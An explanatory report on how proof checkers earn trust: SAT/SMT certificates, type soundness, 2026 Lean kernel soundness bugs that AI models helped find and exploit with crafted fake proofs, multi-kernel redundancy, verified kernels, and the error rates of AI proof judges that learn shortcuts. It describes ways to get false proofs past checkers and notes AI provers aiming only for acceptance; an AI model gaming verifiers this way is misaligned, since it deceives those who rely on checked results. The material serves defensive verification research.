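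The full proof was almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes compressed. The team therefore published a 68-gigabyte file that describes how they divided the cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in another 16,000.

The computation also showed why 7,825 cannot go in either group. In every valid split of the numbers from 1 to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², adding 7,825 to either group would complete a Pythagorean triple. Heule and colleagues left open whether a proof exists that a person could read.

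### The encoding into clauses

A certificate shows only that a list of clauses has no solution, so someone still has to check that the clauses describe the right problem. Suppose the second circuit in the earlier example computes (NOT a) AND (NOT b), but a bug in the translator produces the clauses for OR. The solver would write the same three-line proof, and cake_lpr would correctly accept it, even though the circuits differ when a is 1 and b is 0.

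Philipp found a real case of this in Sundance, a solver for program verification. Its input language lets a user add an assumption and later withdraw it. Sundance ignored the withdrawal, so it could report a contradiction that depended on a withdrawn assumption. Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof, which was valid but addressed the wrong problem.

The risk is greater when one party writes the formula and another relies on the result. Shen and colleagues consider a company that wants to sell a secret circuit design and prove to the buyer that it matches a public specification. If the buyer cannot see the formula, a dishonest seller could prove something about a different circuit. Their protocol therefore includes separate checks that the hidden formula corresponds to the design on sale.

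The program that encoded the Pythagorean triples problem was 19 lines of C, short enough for a person to check by hand. Tan and colleagues report that researchers later verified the encoding in Coq. A translator for a commercial chip design is much harder to read, so a formal proof of the translator is more valuable.

### Answers without a certificate

Many users run solvers without a proof log, and Green and colleagues found that real systems often accept a solver's answer without checking it. In two systems for comparing circuits, their AI-written solvers with proof checking were faster than the existing tools, which did not check proofs. However, a team at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) entered a version of its parallel solver that checked proofs as it ran, and that version performed significantly worse than the main one. The two versions also used different underlying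 solvers, so checking may explain only part of the gap.

Agreement between solvers is a weak substitute for a certificate. CRIL's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), a results page for solvers of a related kind of problem, warns that an unsatisfiable answer "is not reliable", because the organisers could check only that no other solver had found a solution.

The problem is more serious for SMT solvers, which extend SAT solving to numbers, sets and other kinds of data. Program verifiers depend on them. To show that a function returning the larger of x and y never returns less than x, a verifier uses the solver to search for values of x and y for which it does. If the solver outputs "unsatisfiable", the verifier accepts the function. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, works this way with the solver z3, so its users normally have to trust all of z3 as well as the translation from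 Rust into queries.

That trust can be misplaced. Philipp asked z3 to find a set B that contains 0, has only members of {0, 1, 2, 3}, and has four elements when combined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} fits, but z3 returned "unsatisfiable" in every version he tried. Verus does not produce queries about sets of this kind, but a verifier that did could accept a faulty program.

Certificates are harder to design for SMT than for SAT because they have to justify facts about the data, such as that x cannot be both above and below zero, and every simplification the solver made before it started solving. Philipp extended z3 to write such certificates and had AI agents build and verify the checkers. All 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages passed, and checking took about as long as Verus had taken. The packages were his own examples and the checkers, so other code might well produce queries that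 his format cannot handle.

Philipp's checkers do not cover the first stages of the translation from Rust. He knew of three bugs there that let Verus accept a false claim about a program. In those cases z3 correctly finds that the query has no solution, and the certificate is valid, but the query does not accurately represent what the programmer wrote.

### Type checkers

A type checker is the formal checker that programmers use most often. It labels each part of a program with a type, such as whole number or text, and rejects operations that do not fit those types, such as dividing a name by 3. Lean's kernel is also a type checker, but its types can express almost any mathematical statement, which is much more than types in ordinary programming languages can express.

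A type soundness theorem connects the labels to what happens when the program runs. The usual proof has two parts. *Preservation* means that when the computer carries out one step of a well-typed expression, the result has the same type. *Progress* means that a well-typed expression either is a finished value or can take another step. For example, 2 + length("cat") is a whole number. One step turns it into 2 + 3, which is still a whole number, and the next gives 5. The expression 2 + "cat" is stuck if the language has no rule for adding text to a number. Together, the two parts guarantee that a program the type checker accepts never gets stuck in this way.

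Type checking guarantees only what the types express. Suppose a programmer writes a function `isEven` that takes a whole number and returns true or false, but mistakenly makes it return true for odd numbers. An ordinary type checker accepts it because its input and output have the right types. In Lean, the programmer could give the function a type that requires it to return true exactly when the number is even. The checker would then reject the faulty version, but the programmer would also have to supply a proof that the correct version meets the requirement.

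Type soundness matters for proof assistants as well. If ML had allowed a program to turn any type of data into any other, a user of Edinburgh LCF could have turned an unproved formula into a theorem.

Amin and Tate (2015) showed in *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound* that these two widely used languages did allow this. They wrote short programs with a function that converts any type into any other without a cast, the explicit instruction programmers normally need. The function relies on null, a placeholder for a missing object. In Java, some types can have a real value only if one type is a special case of another, so the type checker treats such a value as evidence of that relationship. But null counts as a value of these types even when the relationship is false. A program can therefore use null as evidence that whole numbers are a kind of text, and the type checker accepts it.

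The damage in Java is limited because the virtual machine that runs compiled programs does not rely on this part of the type system. It does its own check and stops the program with an error if the check fails. Few programmers would write such code by accident, and Java's type checker still catches many everyday mistakes. But Java's type system as it stood was unsound, so nobody could have proved a soundness theorem for it.

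Mainstream type checkers are also too large for most users to audit. They are part of a compiler, and they must infer types the programmer left out, choose between functions with the same name, and support new language features. They usually leave no record of their steps for a second program to replay. A user who doubts the result can run another compiler, if one exists, but it may follow the same faulty rules.

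### The checkers side by side

The table compares these checkers with a proof assistant's kernel and with a learned judge. All of them also depend on the hardware and operating system.

| Checker | What the user must trust | Certificate | What "yes" asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant's kernel | The kernel, its logic and axioms, and a person's reading of the formal statement | Yes in Lean and Rocq, as a proof term; LCF-style systems normally discard the steps | The formal statement follows from the axioms |
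| SAT solver with a certificate | The encoding into clauses and the proof checker or, for a verified checker, the tools behind its verification | Yes, usually in DRAT or LRAT | The clauses have no solution |
| SAT solver without a certificate | The encoding and the whole solver | No | The solver reports that the clauses have no solution |
| Mainstream type checker | The language's type rules and the whole type checker | Usually not | The program follows the type rules, which rules out certain errors only if those rules are sound |
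| Learned judge | The whole trained model, the prompt and the software that runs the model | No, though it may give a written explanation | The model judged the work correct |

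## Soundness bugs in kernels and the response to them

A soundness bug in a kernel is a mistake that makes it accept something false. To demonstrate one in Lean, people usually construct a proof of `False`, a proposition that has no proof under the rules. Any statement follows from `False`, so a user who can prove it can also prove both Fermat's Last Theorem and its negation in a few lines each.

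Soundness bugs matter more as more results depend on kernels. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says he values consistency and reliability in mathematics, and lists the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem among the results that people have formalised. People had found soundness bugs before 2026. For example, Carneiro reported in 2024 that his work on verifying a Lean checker had exposed one. In 2026 people began using AI models to look for these bugs, and the models found many.

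### January to June 2026

On January 4, Hanson (2026) posted a short fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*. The proof gave Lean's kernel a value that was labelled as a natural number but was not one. It passed both `lean4checker`, which replays compiled proofs through the kernel, and SafeVerify, which compares a submitted proof with a trusted version of the statement.

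In March, Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to search several proof checkers for ways to prove `False`. The search found seven in Rocq, two in Nanoda (the independent Lean checker written in Rust), one in Lean4Lean (Carneiro's checker), and none in Lean's official kernel. Stérin cautioned that experts gave better hints for the Rocq search, so the counts do not show that Rocq is seven bugs worse than Lean. Finding none in Lean's kernel also did not show that it was free of bugs, and other people found some there within months.

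The results for Nanoda and Lean4Lean mattered because Lean's developers were relying on such kernels as a second line of defence. That same month Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, argued that an attacker would need the same bug in every kernel. By June, slides from Lean (2026) listed the official C++ kernel, Nanoda, Lean4Lean and another Rust kernel called nanobruijn. They also advertised the Lean Kernel Arena, a website where anyone can submit a kernel for testing. The argument for having several kernels was that a disagreement between two exposes a bug that neither would catch alone.

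A kernel also depends on the software it runs on. In April, *who watches the watchers*, a post by kirancodes, described a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The post discusses lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct, but a proof about lean-zip's code does not cover mistakes in the runtime.

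### The Collatz "disproof"

On July 22, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the notes for version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in more direct ways. People who checked untrusted proofs with Comparator, which exports the proof and replays it separately, were safe.

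The next bug did affect them. The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and multiplied by 3 and increased by 1 when odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing had found no exception.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of Nanoda accepted it. De Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of `False` on July 28 and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it that day in Lean 4.32.2.

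The mistake was in how the kernel handles nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. The type is nested if its definition uses it inside another type, as when a family tree is defined as a person together with a list of family trees. The kernel processes such a definition by replacing the nested part with a helper type. This step could discard some of the original information before the kernel had checked it, and an error in the discarded part was enough to prove `False`.

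The elaborator, which turns a user's text into kernel terms, does check this information, so ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, but a program that sent a definition straight to the kernel could. Some people suggested restricting such programs, but de Moura considers this misguided. An attacker can also write compiled files directly or modify memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

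Nanoda checks the place where Lean's kernel had the gap, but its old version failed to verify a type name in a different kind of term. The old version therefore wrongly accepted the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected. Nanoda's current version already had a fix, made a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report of the Nanoda bug. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find the Lean bug had recently become available.

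Lean4Lean would not have helped, because it had the same bug as the official kernel. Carneiro had ported its treatment of inductive types from the official code. The project's description in Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean* warns that the program probably shares some bugs with the C++ kernel and is "not really an independent implementation". Carneiro was also proving Lean4Lean correct, but the proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura expects that finishing the proof for them would have exposed the bug.

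### The search in August and September

After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for bugs. He found several more programming mistakes, and the developers had fixed them by August 1. De Moura published a second postmortem on August 24, covering the bug hunt.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported a different sort of failure on September 9. While testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6, the security company's researchers found a flaw in Lean's function for extracting part of a text. They used it to produce a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean's editor marked with the usual blue ticks. The kernel's rules did not cause the failure. The flaw affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in the next one.

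That version, Lean 4.34.0, came out on September 14. According to the notes from Lean (2026), it also closed three ways to prove `False` that Selsam had reported using OpenAI's internal models.

One soundness bug was in how the kernel cached its comparisons. The kernel often has to decide whether two terms match, and it saved time by grouping terms it had already matched. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it treated A and C as a match too, even if a direct test would have failed to match them. Its answer could therefore depend on what it had compared before. A crafted file exploited this to make the kernel generate a recursion rule whose type disagreed with how the rule computed.

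Another soundness bug was in the Lean kernel's safeguard against extracting data from proofs. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so without this safeguard two equal proofs could yield different numbers, such as 0 and 1, and a user could prove that 0 = 1. To decide whether the safeguard applies, the kernel tests whether it is dealing with a proposition. When it could not determine the answer, it treated the answer as no and skipped the safeguard.

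The remaining route went through the runtime, which counts a program's references to each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could overflow this count and corrupt the kernel's memory.

The developers added further defences in the same release. The kernel now checks the recursion rules it generates. Lean also requires a recent version of GMP, its library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean unsound in rare cases.

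All three routes required a deliberately constructed input, so they are a reason to be careful with proofs from untrusted sources, but not to doubt a project whose authors compile only their own ordinary code. In 2026 the kernel's record remained good against honest mistakes but was much worse against people and models trying to exploit it.

### One bug in each kernel

The record also shows how much a second checker helps. For bugs in the official kernel or its runtime, the table gives Nanoda's result where Lean's developers reported it.

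| Fault in Lean's official checker | Date of fix | Did Nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked information in nested types (the Collatz file) | July 28 | Yes, in an old version, because of a separate bug |
| Selsam's first group of programming mistakes | By August 1 | No |
| Comparisons that depended on earlier ones | September 14 | No |
| Failed test for a proposition treated as "no" | September 14 | Yes |
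| Overflowing count in the runtime | September 14 | No, because it does not use Lean's runtime |

Nanoda would have protected its users in most of these cases, but two false proofs got past both programs. In the Collatz case, the two programs had different bugs. De Moura's argument in March was therefore too optimistic, because an attacker can sometimes get a false proof accepted by using a different bug in each kernel.

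To fool both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an attacker needs a single false step that both programs accept, though possibly for different reasons. Writing one false lemma that exploits a bug in Lean's kernel and another that exploits a bug in Nanoda would fail, because each checker would reject the lemma aimed at the other. According to the notes from Lean (2026) on version 4.32.2, the Collatz bug was especially suited to this kind of attack because it allowed an unrelated bug in another checker to be exploited at the same time.

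Separate authorship makes shared bugs less likely but does not rule them out, as the failed proposition test shows. Chris Bailey wrote Nanoda separately, in a different language, but it accepted the same false proof. Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean did not have the bug, even though it derives from the official kernel. Two programmers can make the same mistake when they implement a difficult rule, and someone porting a program can happen to remove one.

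Redundancy works better against accidents than against attacks. As a made-up example, suppose a faulty tactic sometimes produces bad proofs by accident, and each of two kernels wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of them. If the kernels' mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one in 100 million. But if a shared bug makes each kernel accept one in ten of the bad proofs that the other accepts, both will accept one in 100,000.

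An attacker chooses bad proofs deliberately, so success depends on whether each kernel contains a usable bug that the attacker can find. Suppose the chance of this is 50% for each kernel, the kernels are independent, and the bugs can always be combined. An attack then has a 25% chance of succeeding against two kernels and about a 3% chance against five. If better AI models raise the chance to 90% per kernel, these figures become 81% and 59%. Adding kernels still helps, but much less than it does against accidental errors.

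Someone who receives proofs from strangers, or from an AI whose only goal is to get them accepted, should therefore run more than one kernel and keep them all up to date. According to the notes for a later Lean release, some of the bugs it fixed could also defeat Comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as Nanoda. After the Collatz case, Lean's developers made Nanoda a default part of Comparator's online version and began tracking its updates daily.

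### Kernels with a consistency proof

A more ambitious response is to prove that a kernel has no soundness bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, October 15, 2026) introduced con-leche, the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof of consistency. Anthropic's Claude models Fable and Opus wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

The theorem is that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. The model interprets each Lean type as a set and each term as a member of its type's set, so a proof of a proposition must be interpreted as a member of that proposition's set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. The construction follows Carneiro's earlier model of Lean's type theory.

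The proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent, and Gödel's theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable. If that assumption holds, a correct consistency proof rules out programming mistakes like the gap behind the Collatz file and the failed test for propositions.

Although con-leche is verified, it executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking all of Mathlib, and it finishes in about 100 seconds using eight threads.

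The consistency theorem does not cover the software that runs con-leche, so a bug in Lean's compiler, runtime or arithmetic library could still change the verdict, as the overflowing count did in the official kernel. The trusted base also includes the hardware and a person's reading of the theorem.

This evidence is also somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the consistency proof. If that kernel has another soundness bug, it could have accepted a faulty proof about con-leche. This seems unlikely to have happened by accident, since the known bugs needed specially constructed input, but AI models wrote the proof and could in principle have triggered such a bug. Checking the same proof with other kernels can reduce the doubt. The Lean Kernel Arena's tests include a file named con-leche, which presumably contains the proof. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* shows that kiota, a Rust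 kernel written from scratch, accepted this file in under three minutes. Kiota gave no wrong verdicts on the arena's tests, but it stopped without a verdict on one large file about fluid equations. It also has no correctness proof.

To guard against bugs in Lean's compiler and runtime, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. A mistake in that algorithm would affect both programs. But con-ron uses a different compiler and runtime, and de Moura thinks these are very unlikely to contain the same bug as Lean's. Anyone who checks a proof with both programs therefore relies on the consistency proof for the algorithm and on redundancy for the compilers and runtimes.

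Lean 4.35.0 makes these kernels easier to use. The command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with a stripped-down version of the official kernel. The `--paranoid` option also runs Nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche and con-ron. In addition, it runs a version of the official kernel designed to stop if its memory becomes corrupted, when an ordinary program might continue and give a wrong answer.

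Adding a verified kernel can make an attack much less likely to succeed. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of finding a usable bug in each of four ordinary kernels but only a 1% chance of finding one in a fifth, verified kernel. The chance of fooling all five is at most 1%, even if the other four share every bug. One very strong checker is worth more here than several mediocre ones. The 1% is an invented figure, and nobody has measured the real one for con-leche.

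De Moura writes that the current way of using external kernels does not scale to the largest projects. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines of code, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million, and a repository for a result called the general Courtade–Kumar theorem has more than 50 million. De Moura wants more compact export files, and external checkers that can recheck only the parts of a project that have changed. Until those exist, the largest proofs, which are the hardest for people to read, will also be the hardest to check with several kernels.

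### How much belongs in the kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who helped develop the LCF systems and created Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case on July 30 in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He argues that the trouble comes from Lean's design, because its kernel does too much. His examples are the nested inductive types behind the Lean bug and the recursive functions behind several bugs in Rocq. The kernels of the HOL family handle neither.

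Bertrand Russell wrote in 1919 that postulating what one wants has the advantages of theft over honest toil. Paulson counts the special rules for inductive types in Lean's kernel as theft. The honest toil is to construct the same types from a few basic principles. For example, one can define the even numbers as the smallest set that contains 0 and contains n + 2 whenever it contains n. A tool outside the kernel then has to prove that this set exists and has the expected properties, so a bug in the tool cannot produce a false theorem.

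This work is slow and tedious for the people who build a proof assistant, and Paulson compares it to breaking rocks. But Isabelle's developers have done it for recursive data types and recursive functions in great generality. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. For people whose main concern is soundness, he recommends HOL Light or HOL4, or best of all Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

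He also doubts that stored proofs are worth the memory they take up, and compares keeping them to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. In the Collatz case, the backup failed too. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

Two days later de Moura reported that Nanoda had rejected all of Selsam's new examples. This answers part of Paulson's point, since a user who ran Nanoda would have been safe from those attacks. But Selsam's AI had found the bugs, and Nanoda rejected the resulting proofs only because someone ran it on them. These cases are therefore weak evidence that independent checkers discover soundness bugs in everyday use.

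Stored proofs also let the kernel run in a separate process from the program that produced the proof. Paulson's comparison leaves out this advantage, which de Moura considers one of the main benefits of stored proofs. An LCF-style system normally runs its kernel in the same process as the user's code, where only the programming language protects it, so a separate process adds a barrier against a hostile proof.

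Lean's developers are also trying to simplify the kernel. Arthur Adjedj has begun to implement a renovation plan for it, and he is working on even simpler kernels whose specification would be easier to validate. This amounts to conceding part of Paulson's argument, since complicated rules are harder to implement and understand. But unlike the HOL systems, con-leche keeps inductive types in the kernel and relies on a proof that its handling of them cannot lead to a contradiction. Changing the rules therefore takes more work, because as Adjedj changes the official kernel, Breitner has to make the same changes in con-leche and repair its consistency proof.

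## How a learned judge decides and how often it errs

Developers can find and remove the cause of a bug in Lean's kernel. A learned judge has no written rules to check its verdicts against, so researchers test it by giving it work that people have already marked and counting the disagreements. By late 2026, they had tested judges this way on a few thousand AI-written proofs and smaller numbers of papers written by people.

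### From text to verdict

In a typical setup, Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave a model an olympiad problem, a correct reference solution and a candidate proof. The model reasoned about the candidate and then scored it 0 (incorrect), 1 (partial), 6 (almost correct) or 7 (correct). Grayzel counted 6 and 7 as a pass. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, used the same collection of proofs but counted only a human mark of 7 as correct, so a proof with a small gap can count as correct in one study and incorrect in the other.

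Some judges get a marking scheme along with the problem and the proof. Others get no scheme and have to decide whether an unfamiliar argument succeeds with nothing to compare it to.

A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before, so the judge's reasoning influences its score. But the reasoning does not determine the score the way a kernel's rules determine a verdict. Naik and colleagues looked at flawed proofs that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had accepted, and describe two common patterns. Sometimes the model copied the faulty step into its own reasoning and declared it valid. At other times it filled a gap with its own argument and passed the proof as if the author had supplied that argument. A judge that did this with the one-letter proof about odd numbers would read the second k as a different letter without noting the change. One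 of the team's prompts uses this tendency to fill gaps by telling the model to repair the proof, and then to reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

The wording of the prompt can greatly change the error rate. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested a small open model, Qwen3-30B, on 204 AI-written competition proofs, taking the majority of five verdicts on each. With a general-purpose prompt, the model accepted nearly every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. A stricter prompt raised that figure to 58% but lowered the share of correct proofs that the model accepted to 87%.

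The strict prompt does not work well for every model. Naik and colleagues scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected. The strict prompt lowered this score by 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, because the model began to reject correct proofs.

Models also choose their words partly at random, so the same judge can give different verdicts on the same proof. Users often ask several times and take the majority verdict, or accept the proof only if every verdict is yes. Naik and colleagues combined 12 calls that used eight prompts, such as one for checking each step and another for checking how the proof uses known theorems. They accepted a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts were yes. This raised the balanced accuracy of small models by up to 9.1%, and one of them matched Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

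### What the training rewards

Many judges are general models with a suitable prompt, but researchers also train models specifically to judge, usually by reinforcement learning. The model judges proofs that people have already graded. When its verdict matches the human one, training makes the model more likely to reason that way again.

This rewards agreement with the label, whether or not the model found the error. Mahdavi and colleagues showed that a checker can often match the label without reading any mathematics. They used the Open Proof Corpus, a 2025 collection of AI-written proofs with human verdicts. Their rule rejected every proof whose problem contained the word "triangle", and accepted any other proof only if it contained a line of three dashes. It was right 65% of the time, more often than OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The rule worked because models often got geometry wrong, and because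 the models that wrote the best proofs often separated sections with dashes.

A judge can also learn such shortcuts during training. When the team trained Qwen3-30B on about 3,000 proofs from the corpus, the share of proofs it accepted that were correct rose from 23% to 54% on the 204 competition proofs. The team then tested it on problems with known numerical answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions so that style would help less. The share rose only from 60% to 63% on this test, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect that the model had mostly learned to recognise what a poor proof looks like, such as one with missing justifications.

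One remedy is to reward the judge's explanation as well as its verdict. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts marked the fatal error in each invalid proof, and a second AI model compared the judge's explanation with the expert's. On 94 proofs kept out of training, a judge rewarded only for its verdict rejected 67% of the invalid ones, and one also rewarded for its explanation rejected 72%. Because the set is so small, that difference is a handful of proofs at most.

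The mix of training examples mattered more. When the team added difficult proofs, most of them wrong, the judge became so strict that it accepted only 57% of valid proofs. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs raised this to 81%. In the final version, the judge reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes all eight times. This version accepted 79% of valid proofs and rejected 85% of invalid ones, compared with 63% and 80% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5.

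### Error rates on proofs

In 2025, learned judges looked almost as accurate as human markers. On the Open Proof Corpus, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the recorded verdicts 85.4% of the time, while the human markers had an estimated accuracy of 90.4%. Mahdavi and colleagues report that the leading models were more than 90% accurate on another set, ProofBench.

The researchers then tried using a judge in practice. They had GPT-OSS write 24 proofs for each of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and asked GPT-5, a stronger model, to mark them. All 48 proofs had critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven. The paper gives this as 87.2% accuracy, although 41 out of 48 is 85.4%. Both figures are less impressive than they sound, because a program that rejected every proof would have scored 100%.

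Newer models still accept invalid proofs. Kong and colleagues tested judges on 888 AI-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems, which experts had checked from beginning to end. GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and 26.7% of the invalid ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but also 62.1% of the invalid ones. The team deliberately kept proofs on which a smaller judge wavered, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary proofs. GPT-5 was tested on a different set, so these results don't show that judges have become worse since then.

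Of the 95 valid proofs GPT-5.5 rejected in the error analysis, 94 had only minor issues, such as a conventional omission or an unusual choice of notation. Of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted, two-thirds contained a reasoning error, such as an unjustified leap, and most of the others were incomplete. It rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but sometimes for the wrong reason; its explanation agreed well enough with the experts' in only 55.1%.

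On 31 doctoral-level problems, the models that proved more theorems were also better at rejecting invalid proofs. But some of them also rejected many valid proofs, so proving ability did little to predict a model's overall score as a judge.

A reference solution makes the task easier. Grayzel's judges had one, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human pass-or-fail grade on 85.5% of 200 proofs. GPT-OSS-120B did about as well at $0.0016 a proof, a hundredth of the price. But most of the proofs were wrong, and a judge that failed every proof would have agreed with the human grade 71.5% of the time.

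These tests all used AI-written proofs. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, instead had people plant errors in correct olympiad solutions. Each solution was meant to lose a certain number of marks, which produced 48 flawed solutions with marks from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would give, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Two expert markers agreed at 0.76. No model reached 0.70 even with the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them. Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 marks too many on average.

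### Why extra votes help less than expected

Taking the majority of five GPT-5 verdicts did not stop it from wrongly accepting some of the 48 olympiad proofs, and neither did giving it a correct solution. If the five verdicts on each proof had been independent, each with a 7 in 48 chance of error, the majority would have accepted only about one of the 48. The model evidently kept misjudging the same proofs.

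Ospanov and colleagues found that 16 votes gave only about 5% better agreement than one. They had set the models to vary their output very little, so the 16 answers were probably much alike.

Different models can also share mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), an overview of AI research teams, cites a panel of nine AI judges that was worth only about two independent votes. Several kernels can share a bug too, but it usually takes a specially constructed input to trigger it, while judges share mistakes on ordinary work.

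Requiring all models to agree rejects more wrong proofs than a majority vote does, but it also rejects more correct ones. Grayzel ran three inexpensive models on 1,000 proofs. A majority vote accepted 91% of the correct proofs and, from the published figures, about 16% of the wrong ones. Requiring all three to agree lowered those rates to 78% and about 7%. Even so, human markers had failed roughly one in seven of the proofs that all three models passed.

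### What a "yes" is worth

A reader with an accepted proof wants to know the chance that it is correct. Let p be the share of submissions that are correct, t the share of correct ones that the judge accepts, and f the false acceptance rate. The share of accepted submissions that are correct is then:

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

GPT-5's rate of accepting wrong proofs was 7/48. The olympiad test included no correct proofs, so this example assumes that GPT-5 accepts 95% of them. If it received 2,000 proofs, of which 5% were correct, it would accept 95 of the 100 correct proofs and about 277 of the 1,900 wrong ones, and about 26% of its acceptances would be right. If half of the 2,000 were correct, it would accept 950 correct proofs and about 146 wrong ones, and about 87% of its acceptances would be right.

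Both situations are realistic. In Kong and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.5 proved 49% of the doctoral-level problems and GPT-OSS-120B proved 2%. If the same judge accepted a proof from each model, GPT-5.5's proof would therefore be much more likely to be correct.

The table repeats the calculation for other judges. The tests used different proofs, so it does not rank them.

| Judge | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Chance a "yes" is right if 5% are correct | Chance a "yes" is right if half are correct |
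|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Mahdavi and colleagues) | 95% (assumed) | 14.6% | 26% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 (Kong and colleagues) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Kong and colleagues) | 96.4% | 62.1% | 8% | 61% |
| Trained judge, eight unanimous readings (Kong and colleagues) | 79.4% | 15.0% | 22% | 84% |
| Three models, unanimous, with a reference solution (Grayzel) | 77.7% | about 7% | 37% | 92% |

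The 26% is quite uncertain. With only 48 proofs, GPT-5's real false acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 27%, which would change the 26% to somewhere between about 41% and 16%. The proofs also came from only two problems, so the uncertainty is wider still.

Suppose 5% of submissions are correct and a user wants 95% of acceptances to be right. A judge that accepts 95% of correct work can then accept at most about one in 380 wrong proofs. To show with reasonable confidence that it is this good, it would have to reject more than 1,100 wrong proofs without accepting any. None of these tests is large enough for that, and even then the result would apply only to similar proofs that nobody had selected or written to fool the judge.

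### AI review of people's papers

A paper by a competent researcher is a more favourable case, because most of its steps are probably right. The judge's job also changes to listing possible problems, which the author can check one at a time. A false alarm takes some of the author's time, and a missed error leaves the author no worse off than before, unless the author assumes that anything the judge didn't flag is correct.

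*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler et al., 2026) describes a system that divides a paper into parts, uses more computation on the harder ones, and merges the findings into one report. Authors could use it before submitting to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, and it reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. In a survey, 12% of STOC respondents and 35% of ICML respondents said it had found a significant theoretical error that took over an hour to fix. One author had to change or add seven or eight pages because of a bug that had gone unnoticed for months.

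The survey had 857 responses, and authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to reply. Even so, only 56% of respondents at STOC and 65% at ICML said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

The team also ran a newer version on 26 published mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors, which had led to corrections or retractions. The tool found 26 of the errors, and a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16. In a paper on Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim that the tool refuted with a counterexample. The team did not report the number of false alarms. The models may also have seen some of the corrections in training.

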